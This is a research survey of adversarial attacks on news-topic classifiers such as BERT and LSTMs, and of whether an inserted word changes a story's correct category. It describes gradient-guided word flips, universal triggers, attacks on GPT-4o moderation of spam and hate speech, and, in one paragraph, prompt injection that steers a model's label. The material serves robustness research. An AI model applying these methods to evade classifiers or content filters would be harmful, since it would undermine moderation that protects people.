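They also developed a shortcut based on gradients. The program masks position $k$, which gives the text $s_k$, and computes how the log probability of the gold label would respond to small changes in the mask's vector $e_{\text{mask}}$. It then estimates the log probability with word $w$ in that position as

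$$u_w^{(k)} = \log p(y \mid s_k) + \nabla \log p(y \mid s_k) \cdot (e_w - e_{\text{mask}}).$$

The second term multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two words' vectors. For example, if the gold label has a probability of 95% with the mask in place, the first term is about −0.05. If the second term is −1.5, the estimate is −1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 21%. The program computes only one gradient for each of the 43 positions. Scoring each of the 30,000 words then takes one multiplication of vectors.

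The estimate treats the network as linear around the mask, which is accurate for tiny changes, but the step from one word's vector to another's is not tiny. The program therefore uses the estimates only to rank replacements for testing. It runs the classifier on the most promising ones and stops after a fixed number of consecutive failures. A second round starts with words that have already flipped many other texts in the same category. Because this search can miss flips but never reports false ones, it gives a lower bound on $\kappa$ and an upper bound on $\rho$.

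Brute-force tests of BERT on AG News show that almost any word can flip some texts. In the vocabulary, 95% of words flipped at least 6.5% of the texts each, and the top 0.1%, about 30 words, flipped up to 38.7%. $\rho$ was 90.9%, so the average flip capability was 9.1%. Even with $\rho$ this high, an average text has about 2,700 vocabulary entries that could change its predicted category.

Keywords can't easily explain why flips are spread so widely over the vocabulary, since most of the 30,000 entries are not typical of any news topic. More likely, some texts depend heavily on one word, and almost any replacement at that position removes it. Insertion removes no words, and although one could define a flip capability for it by letting $S(x,w)$ contain the texts with $w$ added, the 6.5% and 38.7% are not estimates of that.

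$\kappa$ also doesn't take meaning into account. A replacement counts even if it makes the sentence ungrammatical or turns a story about a company into one about a sports match. A word can therefore have a high $\kappa$ because the classifier overweights it, because the word changes what stories are about, or both.

SP-Attack, the attack built on these measurements, does apply filters. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ and generates every candidate that replaces one word in the text with one of the 50, about 2,150 candidates for an average item. It tests them in random order until 50 have changed the prediction or none are left. It then selects the successful candidate with the best combination of similarity and fluency.

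On AG News, SP-Attack found a successful one-word change for 82.7% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, counting only results with a similarity above 0.8. It succeeded on 89.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In the same comparison, CLARE succeeded on 84.4% against BERT, but only 38.6% of its successes changed a single word, so it found a one-word change for about 33% of the texts. CLARE was not designed to change only one word, and might have found more one-word changes if it had been.

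Computing $\kappa$ requires gradients, which an ordinary user of a classifier doesn't have. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who computes the list of strong words and leaks it to others. They wouldn't need access to the parameters, since a list of 50 words is easy to use by trial and error.

### One word for every story

A universal trigger takes this a step further. It is a fixed word or sequence of words that an attacker inserts into any text without adapting it. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, searched for the sequence $w$ that raises the classifier's average loss the most:

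$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{loss}(l, f(w \oplus x))\big],$$

where $l$ is the correct label and $w \oplus x$ is the text with the sequence inserted. To move all stories into one chosen category, they instead minimised the loss for that category.

The search starts with random words. For each training text, the program inserts the current words and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to their vectors. It then moves each vector in the direction that raises the loss. The new vector usually doesn't match any real word, so the program switches to the real word whose vector is closest in angle. Repeating this over many texts favours words that work on most of them.

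The main target was an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers. It processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary in a vector. The LSTM classified 93.4% of the AG News test items correctly. Adding "abandonware" to the start of every item cut its accuracy to 49.7%. With the two words "stellarators" and "non-OS", accuracy was 30.1%. With three words it was 25.4%, close to what a classifier would score by assigning every item to Sci/Tech, the category the added words pushed its predictions toward.

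The position made a large difference, as the table of accuracies for the LSTM shows.

| Inserted words | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 51.0% | 45.9% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 29.0% | 27.1% |

This is surprising because the LSTM bases its answer on its summary after the last word, so one might expect the latest words to count most. Behjati and colleagues conclude that the beginning of the text influences the network more. Other designs were less sensitive to a single word at the start. A version that processes the text in both directions kept an accuracy of 89.1% with one word at the start and 81.9% with one at the end. A version that averages its summaries over all positions kept 87.9%. With three words at the start, however, both fell below 29%, so the vulnerability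 to a few words is more general than the drop to 50% from one word, which is specific to one design.

Sci/Tech was also the easiest category to target. One word chosen to push stories towards Sci/Tech lowered accuracy to 55.7%, compared with 79.2% for Sports, 81.9% for World and 84.8% for Business. Behjati and colleagues attribute this to technical vocabulary that rarely appears in other stories, a pattern that produces large log-odds weights. Five words picked at random lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the damage depends on which words the attacker inserts, not on the mere presence of extra words. The word "abandonware", meaning software that its owner no longer sells or supports, would ordinarily be good evidence of a technology story, but in the LSTM it outweighed the full text of reports about sport or politics.

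*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind CLARE) describes a faster search that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019. It scores every word in the vocabulary at once by multiplying the word's vector with the gradient, instead of moving a vector and looking for the nearest word. Xu and colleagues later used the same linear estimate for $\kappa$.

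Li, Liu and colleagues ran the search on AG News, inserting three words at the start of each text to make the classifier choose Business. They measured the share of stories from other categories that it then assigned to Business. The share was 100% for a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, and 30% for an LSTM. It was 2% for a small network with a single layer of self-attention, the component transformers use to combine words. When the three networks were given word vectors from BERT, the shares were between 0% and 4%. These percentages can include stories that the classifier would have assigned to Business without the inserted words, so the trigger may have had no effect in the lowest cases.

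Transformers can be vulnerable to insertion despite the low figures for self-attention and BERT vectors. A universal trigger has to work on nearly every story, while CLARE selects words and positions for each story separately and succeeded on 68.1% of stories with insertions alone. The BERT in the CLARE test was also fine-tuned on AG News, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only the network on top.

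One of the trigger words was "quickinfo", which occurs 1,813 times in the training data, always in Business, far too often for the association to be chance. It is apparently left over from the web links to share prices in Reuters stories. Another was "hellip", the web-page code for an ellipsis, which occurs 80 times, also only in Business. A third, "Spitzer", presumably refers to Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, and 220 of its 238 occurrences are in Business. A reader could connect Spitzer with Business through his cases against Wall Street firms, but "quickinfo" and "hellip" are unrelated to a story's topic.

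To measure how strongly a word $w$ is tied to a category $y$, Li, Liu and colleagues used pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

If a quarter of the data is Business, a word that occurs only in Business articles has a PMI of $\log 4$, about 1.39, whether it occurs once or 1,813 times. Thousands of rare words share this maximum, which explains why "quickinfo" ranked only 13,250th in a vocabulary of 114,068. Sorting words by PMI would therefore be a poor way to find triggers. The gradient search does better because it depends on what the network learned, and a network learns little from a word that appears only once in its training data.

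They also showed that an attacker needs very little news data. Their version of the search uses one text from outside the target category and creates ten slightly altered copies of its vectors to make the gradient more reliable. On AG News, it matched the original search's results on the convolutional network (100%) and the LSTM (30%) when neither used pre-trained word vectors.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

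The attacks described so far, except SP-Attack, date from 2017 to 2021, and all of them target trained classifiers of the older kind. New attacks on such classifiers continue to appear. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a list of word replacements. The program favours lists that bring the classifier closest to an error, creates new lists by mixing two old ones, and adds a further replacement to each. It picks the position of this replacement at random and takes the new word from those that fit the surrounding words.

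Singh and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 73.2% for BERT, from 91.6% to 56.9% for a convolutional network, and from 91.6% to 62.1% for an LSTM. Dividing each drop by the original accuracy gives success rates of about 23%, 38% and 32%. Against BERT, the attack changed 12% of the words, twice the share that CLARE changed, yet it succeeded far less often. The replacements in their BERT example are close in meaning to the original words, such as "Senate" for "Congress" and "ultimate" for "final". An attack that mostly swaps related words has little chance to introduce words from another topic.

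Language models that classify from instructions often return only a category name, without the probabilities that the search uses. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer OpenAI models have since replaced. Their program first collects the target model's answers for 50 texts, sorts the texts and answers into three clusters by similarity, and trains a small substitute classifier to predict the cluster. The substitute provides probabilities, so the rest of the search can run on it.

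For each text, the program finds the least similar cluster and removes words one at a time to see which removals raise that cluster's probability the most. It then replaces those words with synonyms, such as "abhor" for "hate", until the substitute model's output changes or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94. It sends the result to the language model only after this process ends.

With one such query per text, Wang and colleagues succeeded on average on 45.5% of a set of Twitter messages classified by six emotions and 41.4% of a set of film reviews classified by five grades of sentiment. With five versions to try, the averages rose to about 69% on both. These rates are high for synonym replacement, but the categories are close together, and a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success. Wang and colleagues note that language models sometimes produce labels outside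 the list, and by the paper's definition a change from "joy" to an unlisted label such as "happy" would also count.

Small edits had almost no effect in another test on GPT-4o. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B detect spam, hateful or toxic comments and fake news. An older attack that makes changes such as typos, synonyms and added characters succeeded on 0% to 1.15% of the texts. They then had language models rewrite the texts, using feedback on whether each attempt had worked. These rewrites succeeded on 25% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task, the model attacked and the version of the attack.

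A rewrite can add, remove and reorder words, so its success cannot be traced to an inserted keyword. The similarity check also used a language model, and Sultana and colleagues found that Llama gave high scores to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. Some successful rewrites may therefore have lost the content that made the original text spam.

| Attack | Victims | Texts | Success | Was insertion among the edits? |
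|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | BERT, LSTM, convolutional network | AG News | 23%, 32%, 38% | No, replacement only |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Emotions, film reviews | 46%, 41% with one query | No, synonyms only |
| Sultana and colleagues, older small edits | GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B | Spam, hateful or toxic comments, fake news | 0–1% | Characters, but not topic words |
| Sultana and colleagues, rewrites | GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B | The same | 25–100% | Possibly, as part of a rewrite |

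The synonym and small-edit experiments both attacked GPT-4o, and their results may differ so much because the tasks differ. It is usually easier to tell whether a message is spam than whether a review is "negative" or "very negative". Similarly, an inserted word might switch a language model's label between Business and Sci/Tech much more easily than away from Sports, but neither experiment used news.

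*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) tests prompt injection, in which the attacker adds text intended to steer the model's answer directly. For each AG News article, the target is one of the three wrong topics, chosen at random, and the added text is a note about the article's category. This is also insertion, but the note supplies an answer, whereas a topic word like "online" changes the evidence about the story.

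Before any attack, the five systems in that study gave the gold label for 85.5% to 88.0% of the articles in the main run and 82.5% to 86.25% in a larger one, well below the 94% to 95% of a fine-tuned BERT. Part of the gap may arise because a fine-tuned classifier learns the dataset's labeling conventions from training examples, while a prompted model has to infer them. The lower accuracy also affects how to measure keyword insertion on prompted models, because an attack success rate leaves out articles where the model's label already differs from the gold label. Many of these articles are probably on the boundary between Business and Sci/Tech, where one added word is most likely to change the model's label.

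None of these recent experiments adds a single topic word to a news story and then has a language model classify the story by topic. The success rates for insertion on AG News are for attacks on LSTMs, convolutional networks and BERT, and the most recent is from 2021.

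## When an inserted word changes the correct category

An insertion attack counts as successful when it changes the classifier's prediction. Using insertions alone, CLARE moved BERT's prediction away from the gold label on 68.1% of AG News items, but this figure doesn't show how many of those items still belonged in their original category. If the inserted words turned an item into a different kind of story, the change in prediction was correct.

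A classifier can also make a mistake by keeping its answer when the correct category changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels in a picture of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Image classifiers that were too insensitive to such changes still labeled it a 3.

### Four possible outcomes

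Tramèr and colleagues write the correct answer as $O(x)$, where $O$ is an oracle, an imagined source that is always right. $O(x)$ has the same role as $c(x)$ in the basic definition of an adversarial example. The oracle can also return a "garbage class", $\bot$, for an input that nobody could label, such as a scribble that is not a digit. The usual difficulty with news is that two categories fit, so it helps to add another value, "?", for a text that fits two categories equally well or on which competent readers reasonably disagree.

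Suppose the original text $x$ has a settled category, and $x'$ is the same text with a word inserted. The change is then

- label-preserving if $O(x') = O(x)$,
- label-changing if $O(x')$ is a different category,
- unsettled if $O(x') = {?}$.

In practice the oracle is a group of readers and a rule for counting their votes. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed if more than 70% of people agreed on a new label. *Noise Learning for Text Classification* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls a text ambiguous only if fewer than 60% of annotators agree. Suppose six of ten readers put headline (c), "Players' union rejects new contract offer", under Sports and the other four under Business. Under the 60% rule the headline's category has changed to Sports, but under the 70% rule it is unsettled.

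None of this involves the classifier. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses the same idea to divide $S(x)$, the set of all versions of an input that an attacker may produce, into an oracle-invariant and an oracle-sensitive part:

$$OI(x)=\{x'\in S(x): O(x')=O(x)\}, \qquad OS(x)=\{x'\in S(x): O(x')\neq O(x)\}.$$

For keyword insertion, $S(x)$ contains every version of $x$ with an added word or phrase typical of another category. Readers could sort these texts before anyone runs a classifier on them, so that knowing which insertions changed the prediction couldn't influence their judgments.

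Combining the readers' judgment with the classifier's answer gives four outcomes.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct category stays the same** | Correct | Oversensitivity error |
| **Correct category changes** | Invariance error | Correct, if the new prediction is the new category |

The table leaves out unsettled cases and assumes that the classifier was right about the original text. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a similar condition, so that inputs the classifier already got wrong don't count as successful attacks. It calls the two errors "complementary failure modes", and training against one can make the other more common.

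An attack success rate covers only the right-hand column. Suppose an attack changes the prediction on 70 of 100 stories, and readers decide that 45 of the 70 edited stories are still in the old category, 10 have moved to a new one and 15 are unsettled. The success rate is 70%, but the classifier made only 45 clear oversensitivity errors. It may also have made invariance errors on edited versions that the program discarded because the prediction stayed the same.

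### Preserving the meaning and preserving the topic

Many attack papers aim to preserve a text's meaning, but an insertion nearly always adds some. Liang and colleagues inserted an invented sentence about a light aircraft's appearance in a romantic movie, which added a good deal of meaning but left the entry about an aircraft. The single word "Players'" can turn a labour dispute into sports news. A strict test of unchanged meaning would reject both edits, while a looser test based on the amount of added text would reject the aircraft sentence first, even though it leaves the correct category unchanged.

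Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple measure of similarity can fully solve this problem. They call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new story correctly by comparing it with one labelled story from each of the four categories and choosing the category of the nearest. Building the measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

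Counting changed words is not aligned in this sense. "Union rejects new contract offer" and "Workers vote down employer's revised pay deal" share no words, yet both are Business headlines. Adding one word to the first gives "Players' union rejects new contract offer", which may belong in Sports. Similarity scores from neural networks handle paraphrases better, and an attack's filter only has to be right about small edits, which is a weaker condition than the one in the proof. But these scores still measure general similarity rather than whether two headlines share a topic.

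### What makes a category correct

Librarians have long argued about what a document's subject is, often under the name "aboutness". Hjørland's encyclopedia article *Subject (of documents)* describes four methods for identifying a document's subject that the library theorist Patrick Wilson examined in 1968. They are identifying the author's purpose, judging which elements dominate for the reader, counting the concepts and references in the text, and working out which elements are necessary for understanding the whole.

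Counting does little to separate the three headlines, because "football", "online" and "Players'" each occur once. Dominance separates them better. "Online" describes the offer and is subordinate to the dispute, whereas "Players'" identifies one of the two sides. Necessity gives a similar result, since a reader who missed "online" would still understand the story, but one who missed "Players'" would imagine the wrong people. The author's purpose doesn't settle headline (c), because either a sports reporter or a labour reporter could have written it.

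Wilson found each method insufficient and concluded that the notion of a writing's subject is "indeterminate". Hjørland considers this too pessimistic. Cataloguers can still make distinctions that help people find documents, even if the documents are vague.

The main division in the debate is between content-oriented and request-oriented indexing. In content-oriented indexing, the subject is something in the document. The Library of Congress, for instance, tells its cataloguers to assign a heading only for topics that make up at least 20% of a work. In an average AG News item with one word added, 20% would be about nine words, so a single "football" or "online" would never qualify for a heading. But the 20% applies to topics rather than words, and one word can change the topic of a whole headline. "Players'" is one word in six, but it changes who the union represents, so the whole headline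 becomes about a dispute in sport.

This is also the difference between a story's subject and something it only mentions. Some work on aboutness separates what a text takes as given from what it adds, and the entry *subject analysis* credits the information scientist Hutchins (1977) with bringing the analysis of a text's organisation into indexing. In "Union rejects new contract offer", the reader starts with a union and learns that it has rejected something. Inserting "Players'" changes the starting point, while inserting "online" adds a detail to the news about the union. Changing the starting point is more likely to change the category, though it may not.

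In request-oriented indexing, the cataloguer asks where people will look for the document. Hjørland gives the example of a book on Napoleon. A feminist library might index it for what it contains about women of the period, while a historical library might index it differently, and both can be right for their own readers. Similarly, headline (c) could correctly go under Sports on a general news site and under Business at a service for employment lawyers.

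News labels often come from publishers' decisions about where to put a story. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) took most labels for 87,637 French articles from the section names in their web addresses, and describes the label as such a decision rather than an annotator's judgment of the story's topic. The labels that publishers supplied for AG News very likely reflect the same kind of decision.

Agreement among readers is good evidence of the correct category but not proof. Hjørland cites an objection from 1969 that indexers who share a bad principle will be consistently wrong. If ten readers all assume that anything involving athletes is sports news, their agreement doesn't show that a scheme with a different rule is mistaken. The correct category depends on stated definitions, and the four category names in AG News don't determine whether a labour dispute in sport counts as Sports or Business.

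### One label or several

Many news stories have two subjects, and a scheme with one label per story has to drop one of them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) lists common overlaps in its guidance for judging AG News topics, including technology companies' earnings, business deals in sport and conflicts that affect markets. Under this guidance, judges should accept a concept connected to the predicted category even if it also fits others. The prompt in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning* hides such overlaps because it instructs the model to choose the closest topic when unsure.

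The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, publishes a scheme called Media Topics that lets publishers attach several topics to one story. The scheme's 17 top-level subjects include labour, sport, and "economy, business and finance". The original union headline could have both labour and "economy, business and finance". Inserting "Players'" would add sport and leave those two in place, so nobody would have to decide whether the dispute was still about labour.

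Media Topics also has no equivalent of World. Sobhy points this out for the French category International, which records where a story happened rather than what it is about. A classifier trained on IPTC topics assigned 9.3% of the French test articles to "conflict, war and peace", and most of these came from International and domestic politics. A war and a strike at a foreign company can both be World stories in AG News, but they have different Media Topics. Inserting a country name should therefore cause fewer disputes about the correct category in a scheme that has no category for places.

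The usual calculation for several labels differs from the softmax. The classifier computes a separate probability for each category,

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}},$$

and returns every category above a threshold such as 50%. The table compares the two calculations for headline (c), with invented scores and only two categories.

| Headline | Business score | Sports score | One label allowed | Several labels allowed |
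|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "Players'" | 1.2 | −2.0 | Business (96%) | Business (77%) |
| With "Players'" | 1.2 | 1.3 | Sports (52%) | Business (77%), Sports (79%) |

The word adds evidence for Sports without weakening the evidence for Business. If the classifier can assign only one label, its prediction changes from Business to Sports, and an attack program counts that as a success. If it can assign several, it keeps Business and adds Sports, which is probably what a careful reader would do.

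Success needs a different definition when a story can have several labels. Wang and colleagues, who mention articles that are both "Technology" and "Business", define the attacker's goal as minimising the overlap between the old and new sets of labels. Adding Sports while keeping Business would leave an overlap of one label, so it would not be a complete success. Their measure still doesn't account for whether the added label is correct.

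*NatCat* (Chu, Stratos and Gimpel, 2020) uses a similar approach to score classifiers on New York Times articles, which can each have several of 100 categories. The score is highest when a classifier ranks all of an article's correct labels above all the others. The order of the correct labels doesn't affect the score, whereas in AG News, which gives each article only one label, switching the order of two suitable labels can make a right answer wrong.

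Some cases would remain unsettled even if a headline could have several labels. Readers would still have to decide whether "online" adds enough to headline (b) to justify a technology label. But they could disagree about that second label and still agree that the story is about labour or business.

### How often readers disagree with AG News

Readers often disagree with the gold labels of unedited stories. To build a dataset of human labelling errors, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024, *NoisyAG-News*) had 60 non-expert annotators label 50,000 AG News items, 12,500 per category. They split the annotators into three groups of 20, and each item received one label from each group. The groups' labels matched the gold labels on 76.6% to 78.7% of the items, while a fine-tuned BERT matches them on about 94%.

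The groups agreed with each other on 79% of the items. Four equally common labels would match by chance 25% of the time, and correcting for this gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.79-0.25}{1-0.25} = 0.72.$$

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. (This $\kappa$ has no connection with the flip capability of Xu and colleagues.)

Huang and colleagues combined the three labels in different ways, and one can work out from their approximate results how many annotators matched the gold label on each item. The last column shows what to expect if every label had a 77.5% chance of matching, regardless of the item.

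| Annotators who matched the gold label | Share of items | Expected if all items were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 62% | 47% |
| Two | 18% | 41% |
| One | 10% | 12% |
| None | 10% | 1% |

All three annotators rejected the gold label on one item in ten, about nine times the rate in the last column. That column shows roughly what careless mistakes would produce if they were spread evenly over the items. Disagreement is concentrated in particular items, either because two categories fit them or because the gold label is wrong.

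A training experiment by Huang and colleagues indicates that the annotators drew the boundaries between categories in different places from the dataset. BERT matched 93.4% of the gold labels on the original test set when trained on gold labels, but only 85.8% when trained on the annotators' majority labels, about 20% of which differed from the gold ones. Huang and colleagues then changed the gold labels at random, with the same frequency between each pair of categories as in the majority labels. BERT still reached 92.4% when trained on these. Random changes mostly cancel out, whereas the annotators' choices followed patterns in the texts that BERT could learn.

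The annotators also differed from one another. One labeled 93% of the items whose gold label is Business as Business, but also gave that label to many others, so only 53% of this annotator's Business labels matched the gold label. Another labeled only 29% of the gold Business items as Business, but 83% of this annotator's Business labels matched. According to Huang and colleagues, the first tended to call doubtful Business and Sci/Tech items Business, while the second tended to call them World. The comparison uses 5% of each annotator's work, about 125 items, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 93% and 29% is too large to be chance.

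Some of the disagreement is probably due to inattention. Agreement was slightly lower on the full set than in a trial with 4,000 items, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the annotators' concentration may have suffered. But more careful readers also disagree with the gold labels. Three people working on Chu and colleagues' project each labelled the same 60 AG News items, using only the category names and their own judgment. On average they matched 83.8% of the gold labels, compared with 92.4% for a trained classifier. Chu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between how people understand the category names and how the dataset uses them. The three people had no examples from which to learn the dataset's usage. The 83.8% is only approximate because it is based on 180 judgments.

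Liu and colleagues report a far lower figure, with 0.61% of AG News labels wrong or ambiguous. Ambiguous items account for 0.49%, and items where 60% to 90% of annotators agreed on another label account for the other 0.12%. There were no items where more than 90% did. These results are hard to reconcile with Huang's, where all three annotators rejected the gold label on one item in ten. Liu and colleagues explain in detail how they relabelled a set of Chinese hotel reviews, but not how they checked AG News. If the checkers saw each gold label and had to decide whether it was acceptable, they would have accepted most stories that fit two categories.

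Two of their examples show how a label can be faulty. A story about water on Mars, which topped a list of the year's scientific advances, has the gold label World. The checkers changed it to Sci/Tech, so a classifier that answers Sci/Tech is right even though it disagrees with the dataset. A story about drug companies and a group that develops electronic product codes has the gold label Sci/Tech, and the checkers gave it both Sci/Tech and Business. An inserted word that moves the prediction from Sci/Tech to Business therefore replaces one acceptable answer with another.

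### Business and Sci/Tech

Huang's annotators matched the gold labels more often for World and Sports than for Business and Sci/Tech. They put many Business items under World, and many Sci/Tech items under World or Business.

A fine-tuned BERT makes most of its errors between Business and Sci/Tech. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, 30% of BERT's test errors were Sci/Tech items that it classified as Business, and 25% were the reverse. Together, these errors account for about 260 of the 3,800 test items in the two categories. Confusions between Business and World made up another 20% of the errors. BERT may have learned how the dataset labels business stories from abroad, which the human readers had no way of knowing. The labels for technology companies are perhaps too inconsistent to learn fully.

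Many of the errors between the two categories involve stories that treat a technology company as a business. The paper mentions items about Google, PalmOne and Intel that refer to bank reports, stock symbols and earnings, and calls their true class "a bit ambiguous". In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, an expert examining another classifier found a similar group of Business items that the classifier had assigned to Sci/Tech. It treated "google" as a Sci/Tech word in every layer. Google is the main subject of such a story and not just a mention, so counting its name as evidence is reasonable. The mistake, if there is one, is about which aspect of Google matters. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* attributes the overlap between the categories partly to headlines in each that mention the other's subjects.

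People have the same difficulty with economic news in a dataset with different categories. Sobhy's classifier recovered 52% of the Economy labels on articles from four French outlets that it had not seen in training. A person who read 40 of those articles without knowing the source recovered 55%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 15 points, but the result suggests that the text often doesn't determine which section a newspaper chose.

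Attack results partly reflect this overlap. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) attacked an LSTM by changing a numerical representation of each AG News item and turning it back into text. They moved 14.9% of Business items to Sci/Tech and 18.2% of Sci/Tech items to Business, but only 0.7% of Business items to Sports. In one successful attack, a garbled report on Google's shares and profit moved from Business to Sci/Tech. Sooksatra and colleagues describe the new predictions as plainly counter-intuitive to people, but that is doubtful for the Google report.

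Overlap between categories can't explain all of their results, though. They moved 27.7% of Sports items to World, the highest rate for any pair of categories, although readers find Sports the easiest category to recognise. One of these items was about the Houston Astros reaching the baseball playoffs, and it was still about that after the text was altered. This is a clear oversensitivity error, while the Google story is at best an unsettled case, but each counts as one success.

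### Where the headlines tip

Varying the position, grammar and number of the added words shows more exactly when the correct category of "Union rejects new contract offer" changes. The headlines here are invented, and the categories are estimates of how readers would classify them, not survey results.

Position matters a great deal for "football":

| Headline | What "football" describes | Likely category |
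|---|---|---|
| Union rejects new contract offer football | Nothing | Business |
| Union rejects new football contract offer | The contract | Unsettled |
| Football union rejects new contract offer | The union | Sports |

The same word leaves the correct category unchanged at the end of the headline, makes it doubtful in the middle, and changes it at the start. The middle case is doubtful because Union is also the name of a Berlin football club, so a German reader might choose Sports. An attack that tries every position and records only whether one of them worked would therefore mix insertions that change the correct category with insertions that don't.

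The position of "online" has much less effect on the correct category. In "Union rejects new contract offer online", it describes how the union gave its answer, and in headline (b) it describes the offer. "Online union rejects new contract offer" is odd, but most readers would probably still think of a labour dispute. If a classifier switches to Sci/Tech for any of these, it is making an oversensitivity error, or something close to one.

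An inserted word changes the correct category only if it changes what the headline is about and the scheme puts the new subject in a different category. "Programmers' union rejects new contract offer" has the same grammatical structure as headline (c), and "Programmers'" identifies a side in the dispute just as "Players'" does, but most readers would probably keep it in Business. Newspapers usually cover athletes' contracts in the sports section, while a pay dispute at a software company is ordinary business news.

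Adding words to a headline can make its category clearer or less clear. "NFL players' union rejects new contract offer" leaves little doubt that the dispute is in American football, and adding "season opener in doubt" makes it clearly a sports story. "Players' union rejects new contract offer, broadcaster's shares fall" has a second business element, so its category is uncertain again.

The number of stray words can also affect what readers think a story is about. A reader can dismiss one "football" at the end of the headline as a mistake. Four words, as in "Union rejects new contract offer football league coach goal", look more like tags chosen for the story, and some readers would conclude that it is about football. The universal triggers that add three or five technical words to the start of every item could have a similar effect on readers when the item is short.

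A full news item usually prevents an inserted word from changing the correct category. Suppose the headline is followed by "Machinists at the aircraft maker voted on Sunday against a three-year deal that would have raised wages by 4 percent." Adding "Players'" to the headline would contradict this description, so readers would treat the word as an error and choose Business. If the description gave only the date of the vote and the size of the pay rise, nothing would contradict the added word, and readers would believe it.

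One added word is most likely to change a news item's correct category when the rest of the item leaves its subject unclear or already fits two categories. These items are also among the easiest to attack, so some successful attacks will be on stories whose category readers could not have agreed on even before the word was added.

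## Competing definitions of a valid adversarial example

Researchers agree that a successful attack changes the classifier's prediction, but they disagree about what the altered text has to keep. The main definitions come from research with different aims, and they lead to different conclusions about three invented headlines: (a) "Union rejects new contract offer football", (b) "Union rejects new online contract offer" and (c) "Players' union rejects new contract offer". Assume that the classifier labelled each one Business before the insertion and something else afterwards.

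### Changes that nobody can see

In image research, the altered picture had to look the same as the original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces this requirement to an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, who made small changes to the pixels of a correctly classified image. The classifier gave the new image a different label, although people typically couldn't tell the two apart. In a later example by Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon.

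Most later studies use a fixed rule. The attacker receives an image $x$ with label $y$ and may add any change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any single pixel. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's group meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If every image within $\epsilon$ of a panda is also a panda, a program can label the altered image without anyone looking at it. The size limit is therefore a substitute for the condition that the correct answer stays the same. It is a rough one even for images, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change.

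TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for a software library for text attacks, points out that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same. Under a literal reading of the standard, no edit is valid, so all three headlines fail.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes two looser definitions for text. One requires the altered text to look almost the same as the original, and the other requires it to mean the same. Liang and colleagues require instead that the altered text not attract the attention of a reader who hasn't seen the original. Headlines (b) and (c) would pass this test, and (a) would probably fail. But (c) would pass because it reads like an ordinary sports headline, which is not evidence that it still belongs in Business.

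### Similarity above a threshold

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, make a computed similarity score, like the one CLARE uses as a filter, part of the definition itself. For their attack program, TextFooler, an altered text $x'$ is valid if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(x', x) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find the ones that matter most to the classifier. It then replaces those words with near-synonyms, keeping only replacements that score above the threshold, until the prediction changes. Definitions of this type remain common. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) both set an upper limit on a computed distance between the two texts, which amounts to the same thing.

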